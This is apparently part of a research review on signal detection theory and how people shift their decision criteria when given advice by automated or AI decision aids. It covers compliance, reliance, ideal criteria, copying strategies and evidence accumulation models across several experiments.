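In the worked example, c over all the cases is 0.03 with the aid and 0.00 without it. A researcher who computed only this pooled c would report that the aid raised sensitivity and left response bias unchanged. That report would describe the final answers accurately, but it would miss that the person's criterion moved by almost one standard deviation in each direction. The movements cancelled because the aid gave an alert on exactly half of the cases.

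Pooled c can also shift by the same amount for different reasons. The three people in the next table have the same unaided performance as the person in the example, and all have a pooled c of about −0.4 with an aid.

| Behaviour | Compliance | Reliance | Pooled c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows alerts as in the example, but treats cases without one as if there were no aid | 0.85 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Pays no attention to the output, but answers "signal" more often to everything | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
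| Responds to both outputs as in the example, but has an aid that gives an alert on 98% of signal cases and 40% of noise cases | 0.85 | 0.98 | −0.42 |

The second person's compliance of 0.38 and reliance of −0.38 have to be read together. They show that the criterion is the same whatever the aid shows, while compliance alone would suggest moderate use of the alerts. The third person responds to each output exactly as the person in the worked example does, but pooled c is clearly liberal instead of neutral, only because the aid's threshold is different.

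Chavaillaz and colleagues found that c fell among screeners with the aid, but this figure is also pooled. The fall probably came from the alerts, since screeners agreed with the aid's silence hardly more often than expected.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use pooled c to compare ways of presenting AI assistance. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set, which was difficult because some of the words were misleading. The assistance came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without it, in one of five groups:

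| Assistance | Difference in c from the group without AI |
|---|---|
| None | (baseline c = 1.16) |
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The differences are regression coefficients (written β̂ in the paper) and are unrelated to signal-detection β. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people require and so introduce a "hidden bias" that comparisons of accuracy do not reveal.

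The experiment shows that recommendations changed people's overall readiness to answer "present". People were randomly assigned to interfaces, so the groups should have been similar otherwise. The change affects which errors people make. If d' were 1, the experiment's largest fall in c, from 1.16 to 0.82, would mean that people found 37% of the themes present instead of 25% and wrongly reported 9% of absent themes instead of 5%.

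"Bias" is a questionable name for this, because a c of 0.82 is still strongly conservative and the recommendations moved people towards the neutral point. Whether that was harmful depends on how often themes were present and on which errors matter more. The group with the recommendation alone differed from the group with tools alone by 0.10, and each coefficient has a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were of similar size, that difference could easily be due to chance. The explanation group was 0.25 below the group with tools alone, which is harder to attribute to chance.

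The lower c could reflect compliance, meaning that people accepted the AI's word when it recommended "present", but people who followed both recommendations equally could have produced the same result. Suppose that d' is 1 and unaided c is 1.16, that the AI is right on 70% of signal cases and 70% of noise cases, and that compliance and reliance are both 0.7. Pooled c then falls to 0.93, a shift of −0.23, although neither the AI nor the person's use of it favours "present". This happens because someone so conservative already answers "absent" to nearly everything, so a recommendation of "present" can change many more answers than a recommendation of "absent". In this example d' would also rise, to about 1.3. Benk and Miller found no such difference in d' between the groups, but their estimates were rough because each person made only ten judgements per phase.

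Separate scores are also difficult to calculate because each person makes few judgements. An AI that is right 70% of the time makes about three errors in ten cases, some of them false recommendations of "present" and others of "absent". Each person's false-alarm rate after a recommendation of "present" would therefore be based on at most three cases, and often on one or two. Benk and Miller also found that c fell between the training and test phases in the groups given a recommendation alone or with an explanation. The feedback may have taught these people to accept "present" more readily or to discount "absent", and pooled c would fall in either case.

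## How far should a person's criterion move after advice, and how far does it move?

A compliance score of 0.8 shows that a person's criterion moved after an alert, but not whether it moved too little or too far. To judge that, we can use signal detection theory to calculate where an ideal user would put the criterion for any combination of base rate, payoffs, aid and person. In most experiments, people's criteria have moved in the right direction but not far enough.

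### The best criterion without an aid

The rule that a person should answer "signal" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p holds if all errors are equally bad. Often they are not, since missing a bomb is worse than searching a harmless bag. Let V stand for the value of an outcome, and let P be the probability that a case is a signal after the person has looked at it. Compared with answering "noise", answering "signal" gains V(hit) − V(miss) if the case is a signal and loses V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm) if it is not. So "signal" is the better answer when

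P × [V(hit) − V(miss)] > (1 − P) × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)]

By Bayes' theorem, the odds P/(1 − P) equal the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Substituting this and solving for the likelihood ratio gives the ideal β, written β*:

β* = (1 − p)/p × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students play quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of the items were defective. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Based on the base rate alone, the optimal β (β*) would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The payoffs multiply this by 2/3, so β* is 1, and a student working alone should be neutral.

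Since ln β = c × d', the ideal c follows from β*:

c* = ln β* / d'

### One criterion after an alert, another after no alert

An aid's output changes the probability that a case is a signal before the person has weighed any evidence of their own. After an alert, this probability is the PPV, and after no alert it is 1 − NPV. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed that people with an aid therefore use two criteria, one for each output. This is the contingent criterion model. With equal payoffs, the ideal values are:

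β* after an alert = (1 − PPV)/PPV

β* after no alert = NPV/(1 − NPV)

With unequal payoffs, the same payoff ratio as before multiplies both.

The formulas assume that the person and the aid err independently once the true state is fixed. For instance, bags with bombs that the aid misses must look no more harmless to the screener than bags with bombs that it catches, and bomb-free bags that trigger a false alert must look no more suspicious than other bomb-free bags. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, express this assumption by saying that the human and the system observe different, uncorrelated properties of the same case. If the same cases mislead both, the person's own impression partly repeats information from the alert, and the formulas count that information twice.

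Suppose an aid's PPV is 90%. Then β* after an alert is 0.11, and its natural logarithm is −2.20. For a person with a d' of 1, c* is −2.20, but for a person with a d' of 3 it is −0.73. The person with the lower d' should accept nearly every alert, including about 96% of the false ones, because their own evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh the aid. The person with the higher d' should accept 99% of the true alerts but only 22% of the false ones.

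An expert whose criterion moves less than a novice's may therefore be giving the aid the right weight. For example, if both have a neutral criterion when working alone, an alert might move the novice's to −1.5 and the expert's to −0.73. The novice's criterion has then moved about twice as far, but the novice is still giving the aid too little weight.

The next table gives the ideal shift in each direction when half the cases are signals, the payoffs are equal, and the aid's PPV and NPV are the same.

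| PPV and NPV | Person's d' = 1 | Person's d' = 2 | Person's d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 96% | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

When signals are rare, the ideal criterion can be conservative even after an alert. The simulated explosives detector of Huegli and colleagues had a PPV of 27%, because only 4.2% of the images contained a bomb. With equal payoffs, a screener with a d' of 2 should have a c of 1.56 without the aid, 0.50 after an alert and 2.21 after no alert. Someone who saw only the 0.50 might think the screener was resisting the alerts, although the criterion had fallen by 1.06.

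The size of the ideal shift does not depend on the base rate or the payoffs. An alert multiplies the odds of a signal by h/f, the aid's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, whatever the odds were before. For a person whose unaided criterion is already ideal:

ideal compliance = ln(h/f) / d'

ideal reliance = ln[(1 − f)/(1 − h)] / d'

If the unaided criterion is not ideal, the scores are harder to interpret. A screener who was neutral when working alone, even though bombs are rare, would have to raise the criterion from 0 to 0.50 after an alert to reach the ideal. This shift would count as negative compliance, although the alert is useful and the screener would be using it perfectly. Experiments in which half the cases are signals and all errors are equally serious avoid this problem, provided that people are roughly neutral when working alone.

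The two ideal shifts can also differ greatly. In a second experiment in their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer used an aid that flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. For a person with a d' of 1, ideal compliance with this aid is about 0.4 and ideal reliance is about 4.5. Ideal reliance is much higher because an alert is only weak evidence of a defect, while an item the aid does not flag is almost certainly intact.

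Under the model, a person can also be right to overrule a good aid. In a numerical example from their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer give the aid a d' of 2 and the person a d' of 1.5. Signals make up 20% of the cases, and misses cost more than false alarms. After an alert, the probability of a signal is 72%, and β* is about 0.26. But the person's own evidence strongly suggests noise, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, which lowers the probability of a signal to 8%. Because this ratio is below β*, the person should answer "noise", even though the aid is the better detector. Ignoring one alert, even a correct one, therefore does not prove that someone uses an aid too little.

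### People shift in the right direction but too little

A worthless warning is equally likely in signal and noise cases, so h/f is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the criterion should not move. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students adjusted only partly to how valid a warning was and never stopped responding to worthless ones. They found worthless warnings particularly hard to ignore when the display integrated them with the information they had to judge.

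In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (Maltz and Meyer, 2001), participants saw a red or green cue, then a briefly displayed number indicating a temperature, and had to decide whether to halt production. They tended to ignore cues of no or low validity and to rely only on highly valid ones. Ignoring the cues with no validity was correct, but a cue of low validity should still shift the criterion slightly. Having cues at all also changed participants' general willingness to take risks, which could move the criterion whatever the cue showed.

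Later researchers compared people's criteria directly with the ideal ones. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) report that Elvers and Elrif (1997), Meyer (2001) and Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found shifts in the expected direction that were smaller than ideal. They also ran three experiments with 113 people in total. Participants judged whether an image of random blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. After practising both with and without an aid, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every answer whether it was correct. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time.

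The aid raised people's d' by 0.54 on average. The criteria moved about half as far as they should have:

| | Mean c | Ideal c |
|---|---|---|
| Aid answered "orange" (signal) | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| Aid answered "blue" (noise) | 0.60 | 1.19 |

With ideal criteria, d' would have been 0.69 higher. Even leaving every decision to whichever was the better detector, usually the aid, would have raised it by 0.29. In two of the experiments the aid displayed the strength of its evidence, and in one of these people won or lost points for each answer, but neither the display nor the points seemed to help. Bartlett and McCarley connect the small shifts with "sluggish beta", a general tendency to adjust the criterion too little when base rates or payoffs change. They also warn that people can produce similar shifts by following an aid in some way other than moving a criterion.

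Douer and Meyer's experiments show how the shortfall depends on the person as well as the aid. In their first experiment, 60 students judged whether rectangles came from a population of long, defective items or short, intact ones. The researchers set the overlap between the two populations so that some students would have a d' of 1 and others a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with two aids, one with a d' of 1 and the other with a d' of 2.3. The "gap" in the next table is c after no alert minus c after an alert, which equals compliance plus reliance.

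| Person's d' (intended) | Aid's d' | Ideal gap | Actual gap | Ideal joint d' | Actual joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with a low d' and a good aid fell furthest short of the ideal gap. The d' of their final answers with the aid (the joint d') was also lower than the aid's own d', so they would have done better to follow the aid and ignore the rectangles. Douer and Meyer suggest that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's.

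Some of that shortfall may come from the measurement. The researchers analysed 50 trials with each aid, and the better aid gave only about four false alerts. An ideal student with a d' of 1 would usually have answered "defective" to all four, giving a false-alarm rate of 1. The usual corrections replace that rate with a lower value, which makes the shift look smaller. The low joint d' is better evidence of underuse because it is calculated from all 50 trials.

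Newer experiments found the same dependence on the aid and the task. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's discrimination, but people were closest to ideal performance with the 60% aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, aided performance was furthest from ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people also used an aid suboptimally when searching for a target in simulated luggage.

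The formula for c* helps to explain this pattern. The ideal shift is larger when the aid is more reliable and when the task is harder for the person, meaning their d' is lower. For a person with a d' of 1, it rises from 0.41 with an aid that is 60% reliable to 3.18 with one that is 96% reliable. If people's shifts grow more slowly than that, they will be close to the ideal with poor aids and far from it with good ones. People who come close to the ideal with a 60% aid have not necessarily judged it well, since they would lose very little by ignoring it completely.

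### When the shift is right but performance is not

In Wiczorek and Meyer's product-sorting experiment, half of the products were faulty and every error lost the student ten points, so base rates and payoffs don't complicate the results. The researchers adjusted the bars that students judged so that the students' own ability would fall between those of the two aids. Students working alone averaged a d' of 1.79, compared with 2.6 for the better aid and 1.05 for the weaker one.

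The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 20, one for each combination of aid and feedback. All the students got feedback during practice, and half also got it during the main trials. Students with the aid saw a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass" one second after each picture.

The formulas above give the ideal shifts, which Wiczorek and Meyer did not compare with the scores. If the students were neutral when working alone, as they should have been, compliance and reliance should both be ln(0.9/0.1)/1.79 = 1.23 with the better aid and ln(0.7/0.3)/1.79 = 0.47 with the weaker one.

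| Aid's PPV and NPV | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| 90% | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 70% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

Both scores were significantly higher with the better aid and with feedback. Students with the better aid shifted their criterion too little without feedback, as people usually do, but came close to the ideal with it. This suggests that people can make large enough shifts if they learn how often they and the aid are right. Students with the weaker aid were also near the ideal on average, except that their reliance was low without feedback.

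To see what these shifts should have done for performance, we need the joint hit and false-alarm rates. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, gives formulas for these. The function Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Below, d' is the person's own sensitivity, h and f are the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, and c₁ and c₀ are the person's criteria after an alert and after no alert:

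joint hit rate = h × Φ(d'/2 − c₁) + (1 − h) × Φ(d'/2 − c₀)

joint false-alarm rate = f × Φ(−d'/2 − c₁) + (1 − f) × Φ(−d'/2 − c₀)

For the weaker aid, h is 0.7, f is 0.3 and the ideal criteria are −0.47 and 0.47. The joint hit rate is 0.7 × 0.914 + 0.3 × 0.663, or 0.839, and the joint false-alarm rate is 0.161, so the ideal joint d' is 1.98. Putting the students' actual average shifts into the same formulas gives the joint d' that we would expect from those shifts:

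| Aid's PPV and NPV | Feedback | Ideal joint d' | Joint d' expected from the shifts | Actual joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 90% | No | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 70% | No | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

All four groups discriminated worse than expected from their criterion shifts. With the weaker aid, students shifted their criterion by about the right amount, yet their d' fell from 1.8 to 1.6 when it should have risen to about 2.0. Feedback made no difference. With the better aid, students who got no feedback did not discriminate significantly better than students working alone, although always following the aid would have given them a d' of 2.6.

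Differences between students account for part of the gap. If some students shift too much and others too little, the average shift can be ideal even though most students' shifts are not. These differences matter most for the group with the better aid and no feedback, where scores varied widely. But they cannot easily explain why the weaker aid did harm. By the formulas, a student who shifted by the same amount in both directions would have kept a d' of at least 1.79 with any shift up to about 1.0, which is twice the ideal. A drop in d' to 1.6 would have required shifts of about 1.35.

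The students probably used the bars less well when they had the aid. Given how far they shifted their criteria, their own d' would have to be about 1.4, rather than 1.79, to produce a joint d' of 1.6. They may have looked less carefully, varied their criteria from one product to the next, or accepted the aid's answer on some products without weighing it against the bar. Reporting d' separately after "Sort out" and after "Pass" would show whether discrimination fell within each set of cases, but not why.

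The order of the tasks is another possible cause, because every student worked alone first and with the aid later. Boredom or tiredness could have lowered d' in the long final block, while practice would have raised it. No group continued without an aid for comparison.

The students in Douer and Meyer's study who had a high d' and a poor aid showed a similar pattern, with an ideal gap of 0.7 and a joint d' of 2.1 instead of 2.3. This is weaker evidence because the researchers set those students' d' by choosing the rectangles and did not measure it without an aid, so the students may never have reached 2.3 by themselves.

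### Should people ignore a weak aid?

According to the contingent criterion model, the weaker aid could have increased the students' sensitivity, although Wiczorek and Meyer argue that it could not and that students should therefore have ignored it. The aid's d' of 1.05 is lower than the students' own, but if its errors are independent of theirs, its advice still contains information that they lack. When the bar is about as likely to come from a faulty product as from an intact one, following an aid that is right 70% of the time is more accurate than guessing.

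The disagreement is partly about whether the aid's judgements are independent of the person's. Wiczorek and Meyer themselves recommend pairing people with aids only when the two use different information or process it differently, and otherwise giving the task to whichever is better. An aid that only repeats a poorer version of the person's own judgement adds nothing, so the person is right to ignore it. A weak chemical sensor can still help a screener who looks at X-ray images, because it can detect explosives that look like harmless objects.

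It is also partly about whether people can use a weak aid as the model requires. For 200 products, a student with a d' of 1.79 and a neutral criterion would be right about 163 times alone and 168 times with ideal use of the weaker aid. A joint d' of 1.6 corresponds to about 158. The way the students used the aid therefore lost them about five correct answers, roughly as many as ideal use would have gained them. *Beyond AI advice* similarly finds, in a model of advice from AI, that taking more advice can hurt when the person is more accurate than the AI.

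Ignoring the aid was sound practical advice for these students, since even feedback on every answer did not teach them to benefit from it. But that does not mean the ideal shift was zero. A researcher who assumed it was would count every positive score with the weaker aid as overuse. One who used the contingent criterion model would find compliance and reliance about right, and would look for the problem in how well the students judged the bars.

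## Does a shifted criterion show how the person used the advice?

A shifted criterion shows that the person's answers moved towards the aid's, but not how the person reached them. Researchers calculate c from the answers alone, so any habit that makes people agree with the aid more often lowers c after alerts and raises it when there is no alert. The person may have weighed each case against a lower or higher criterion, as the contingent criterion model assumes, or they may have copied the aid's answer on some cases and ignored it on the rest. Bartlett and McCarley raise this problem in their study with the blue and orange dots.

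### How copying the aid changes c

Suppose a person has a d' of 2 and a c of 0 when working alone, and so answers "signal" to 84.1% of signal cases and 15.9% of noise cases. With an aid, the person copies its answer on a random half of the cases without considering the case at all. On the other half the person ignores the aid and judges exactly as before. After an alert, all the copied answers are "signal", so

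hit rate after an alert = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.841 = 0.921

false-alarm rate after an alert = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.579

After an alert, the z values for the hit and false-alarm rates are 1.41 and 0.20, so c is −0.80. After no alert, the rates are 0.421 and 0.079, and c is 0.80. The person scores 0.80 on both compliance and reliance, although their criterion stayed neutral on every case they judged themselves.

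Someone else might get the same two scores by really moving the criterion:

| | Hit rate after an alert | False-alarm rate after an alert | c after an alert | d' after an alert | Joint d' with a 93% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid on half the cases | 92% | 58% | −0.80 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Moves the criterion by 0.80 | 96% | 42% | −0.80 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The second person benefits much more from the aid, because they can still reject a false alert when there is strong evidence against it. The first person accepts half of the false alerts, however harmless the case looks.

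The two people differ in their d' after an alert. Moving a criterion leaves d' unchanged, but the person who copies the aid ignores their own evidence on half the cases, so their answers separate signal from noise less well. If d' is clearly lower within each of the aid's outputs than without the aid, there is reason to doubt that the person only moved their criterion.

A lower d' does not prove copying, because d' also falls when a person looks less carefully with an aid present. It falls too when the person's criterion varies from case to case. If the criterion varied around its average with a standard deviation of 1.3, a d' of 2 would fall to about 1.2. Copying an alert is the extreme form of this variation, since it amounts to a criterion so low that any evidence passes. Cases that are hard for both the person and the aid can also lower d'. In the earlier example of someone who never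 saw the aid's output, d' was 1.68 over all the cases but only 1.27 for the cases with an alert.

Copying can also shift a pooled c. In their experiment with sets of words, Benk and Miller took the lower c of people with AI recommendations as a sign that they required less evidence. Suppose someone has a d' of 1 and a c of 1.16, the unaided value in that experiment, and the AI is right on 70% of both signal and noise cases. If this person copies the AI on 12% of the sets and judges the others as before, c falls by 0.20. If they copy it on 22%, c falls by 0.34. Benk and Miller found almost exactly these falls for a recommendation alone and for one with an explanation, respectively. In the example, d' falls only to about 0.9, a change their experiment could easily have missed. Their participants may have required less evidence, or they may have copied a few of the AI's answers.

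Copying need not be careless. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who first decides whether to accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone, and for whom solving it takes effort. If the effort costs k points, a correct answer earns G points and a wrong one loses L, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right < k / (G + L)

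If the gain from a right answer (G) and the loss from a wrong one (L) are both 1, and the effort of examining the evidence subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, a person who would be right 90% of the time should still accept the answer of an AI that is right 86% of the time. The person has no criterion on those cases, because they never examine the evidence.

### Rules for combining two judgements

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with seven rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's. In the formulas below, H and F are the person's unaided hit and false-alarm rates, and h and f are the aid's.

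The optimal version of the **contingent criterion** model uses the ideal criteria from the previous section. The suboptimal version allows any pair of criteria, so it is easy to fit to existing data but useless for predicting how well people will do.

Under **best decides**, either the person or the aid makes every decision, whichever has the higher d', so the joint d' equals the higher of their d' values. The person has to know which of them has the higher d'. If it is the aid, the person always answers "signal" after an alert, so c has no finite value.

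Under **coin flip**, the person keeps their answer when the aid agrees and picks between the two answers at random when it disagrees. The joint hit rate is 0.5 × (H + h), and the joint false-alarm rate is 0.5 × (F + f). Copying the aid on a random half of the cases gives the same results, because copying changes the person's answer only when the two disagree.

**Probability matching** is the same rule with a different rate of copying. The person defers as often as the aid is right, so if the aid's reliability is R, the joint hit rate is R × h + (1 − R) × H, and the joint false-alarm rate is calculated the same way. People often do this when they bet on uncertain events. If an outcome occurs 70% of the time, they choose it about 70% of the time. If the aid is better than the person, copying it every time would be more accurate.

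**Optimal weighting** requires an aid that shows how strong its evidence is. The person averages the two strengths, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge, and the joint d' is the square root of (person's d')² + (aid's d')². No other rule does better if the two judge independently. With **uniform weighting**, both judges count equally, and the joint d' is the sum of their d' values divided by √2. For a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, the joint d' is 3.61 with optimal weighting and 3.54 with uniform weighting, so getting the weights slightly wrong lowers it very little.

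A person following the seventh rule answers "noise" only if both they and the aid judge it to be noise. They accept every alert, and rely on their own judgment when there is no alert.

The archived manuscript of the paper contains misprints in several formulas. The optimal weighting formula is missing its squares, and the formula for c has a minus instead of a plus between the two z values.

### Which rule do people follow?

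In Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, the 93% reliable aid raised people's d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. The gap between c after no alert and c after an alert was 1.26, 1.33 and 1.27. (The mean criteria given earlier, −0.54 and 0.60, come from a model the researchers fitted to all the data, and imply a slightly smaller gap.) The next table compares the combined results with the rules' predictions, which follow from the average errors the paper reports.

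| | Rise in d' with the aid | Gap in c |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.54 | not given |
| Uniform weighting | 1.46 | not given |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 1.23 | 2.7 |
| "Noise" only if both agree | 1.00 | infinite |
| Best decides | 0.83 | not given |
| Probability matching | 0.65 | 4.0 |
| Coin flip | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| **What people did** | **0.54** | **about 1.3** |

Probability matching comes closest to predicting the rise in d', but it assumes people agree with the aid so often that the predicted gap in c is three times the observed gap. Coin flip comes closest to predicting the gap in c but predicts only half the rise in d'. Neither rule describes what people did, but a researcher who looked at only one of these measures would have picked whichever rule fit it best.

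The gap in c is a rough measurement. The aid made only about seven errors per person, so c after an alert depended on three or four false alerts. Bartlett and McCarley also used the loglinear correction, which pulls extreme rates towards 0.5. For a person with a d' of 2, it would shrink an ideal gap from about 2.6 to 2.3 and a probability-matching gap from 3.9 to 3.0, both still far above 1.3.

Two more flexible accounts remained. In the contingent criterion model, people move their criterion by less than they should. In the copying model, they copy the aid on some share of their disagreements with it, and the share can differ from person to person. Bartlett and McCarley fitted both models to the data and compared them using a score that falls with closer fit and rises with complexity. Lower is better, and a difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence. The contingent criterion model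 scored 2,375 and the copying model 2,374. Best decides scored 2,652, and the rule of answering "noise" only if both agree scored 4,120.

Bartlett and McCarley preferred the contingent criterion model because they found it more plausible. The copying model fit as well as it did only if people's rates of copying were spread evenly between never and always, and they thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency. The contingent criterion model, by contrast, implied that people consistently moved their criterion too little. This argument is fairly weak, because the intervals they cite for the shortfall describe the group's mean criteria, and a mean can fall short even if some people do not. People also differ greatly in how they use aids. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, three of the airport screeners never switched theirs on.

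The size of the rise in d' also counts against explaining the gap by criterion shifts alone or by copying alone. For a person with a d' of 2 and a gap of 1.3, the aid would raise d' by about 0.95 if the gap came entirely from moving the criterion, and by about 0.33 if it came entirely from copying the aid on about 40% of cases. The actual rise of 0.54 lies between the two, which could happen if people did some of each, if they moved their criterion erratically, or if their rates of copying differed widely.

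Results with less reliable aids rule out copying at a fixed rate. If a person with a d' of 2 copied a 60% reliable aid on half the cases, their joint d' would fall to about 1.2, and with probability matching it would fall to 1.0. But people with a 60% reliable aid in Bartlett and McCarley's later experiment performed close to the ideal, which is a d' of about 2.0 for someone whose own d' is 2. They must have copied the aid much less than half the time, or not at all.

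People seem to do worse when they have to search for the target. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with text advice that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied when the advice appeared, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common the target was. In all three, performance was closest to the prediction of the coin-flip rule, the least efficient rule the researchers considered, and well below what people had achieved with the dots. This does not mean that participants decided at random whether to believe the aid, because someone who stopped searching early after seeing the advice would also gain little from it. A knife is also easier to overlook than the dominant colour of an image.

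Varying the difficulty of the cases is a better way to separate the two accounts. A person who moves a criterion will overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas a person who copies at random is equally likely to overrule it whether or not they are confident. The two accounts also predict opposite effects of a person's d' on the criterion scores:

| Person's d' | Compliance if the person copies a 93% reliable aid on half the cases | Compliance with the ideal criterion |
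|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

If people copy the aid at random, those who are better at the task get higher compliance scores even when they copy no more often. They make few errors of their own, so copying has a more visible effect on their answers. If people instead set ideal criteria, those who are better at the task get lower scores because they need the aid less. A researcher who finds that experts "comply more" than novices could therefore be comparing two groups that copy equally often.

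Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, participants used numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present, and the average readings for signal and noise were farther apart for some participants than for others. The researchers fitted the contingent criterion model, a model of copying the aid on some trials, and a mixture in which people choose randomly between the two strategies on each trial. The mixture fitted best. Its greater flexibility may partly explain this, but it is also consistent with the in-between rise in d' in the dot experiments. If the mixture is right, a person who mostly weighs the evidence can have the same compliance score of 0.5 as someone who mostly copies the aid.

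*Leaving money on the table*, by Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley, also varied difficulty, but its results do not separate the two accounts. The experiment compared people only with the ideal, and they would fall further behind it as the ideal shift grew whether their criterion shifted too little or their rate of copying changed too little.

### What response times add

Researchers cannot answer some of these questions from hit and false-alarm rates alone, even with unlimited data. In signal detection theory, adding a constant to the evidence for "signal" after every alert affects the answers exactly as lowering the criterion by that amount does. To distinguish a change in how people process the evidence from a change in how much evidence they require, researchers also need response times.

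Evidence accumulation models use both choices and response times. In these models, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives the first answer whose evidence reaches its threshold. Advice could give the recommended answer a head start, which has the same effect as lowering its threshold and is the closest equivalent to moving a criterion. Alternatively, it could change how fast the evidence builds up. A head start matters most for quick answers, because later evidence has less time to outweigh it, while a changed rate keeps acting for as long as the person deliberates.

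Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, fitted such a model to 24 people who played air traffic controllers. Each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half of them with advice that was right 90% of the time. Participants were about as accurate as the aid:

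| | Accuracy | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Matching cases without advice | 89% | 2.03 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Matching cases without advice | 89% | 2.02 s |

If "conflict" is the signal and the averages hold for both kinds of case, the hit rate after an alert is 94% and the false-alarm rate is 27%. That gives a c of −0.47, compared with about 0 without advice, and a compliance score of 0.47 by the usual formula. Yet in the model, hardly any of this shift came from changes in thresholds. The advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed, and only slightly sped up the build-up for the answer it recommended. The estimated slowing was 10 to 13 times its standard deviation, while the estimated speeding-up was 2 to 3 times its standard deviation. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version of the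 model in which advice gave the recommended answer a head start, and found no support for it.

The result also counts against copying. Slowing one answer does not by itself produce the other, so participants still needed information from the aircraft to respond. They had good reason to look, because they lost nine times as many points for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice. The researchers warned them that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was much larger, but did not tell them its exact size. Strickland and colleagues accept that people might treat advice differently if following it were less risky or if the aid were better at the task than they were.

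A later experiment supports the second possibility. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used the same kind of task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser. With the more reliable one, the advice added evidence for the recommended answer, which gave the aid more direct control over the decision. So the same fall in c could reflect different processes with different aids, and a researcher who compares compliance across levels of reliability may not be measuring the same process at each level.

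The evidence for slowing is weaker in newer data. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, reanalysed an experiment in which people sometimes also had to watch for particular aircraft call signs. With this extra task, the data favoured slowing over no slowing by a factor of 547. Without it, the factor was 1.0, which favours neither, although the estimated probability of some slowing was still above 99%. Removing every effect of advice on the rates made the model fit far worse. This shows that the advice mattered, but not that it acted on the rates instead of the starting point, because the comparison did not include a model in which advice shifted the starting point.

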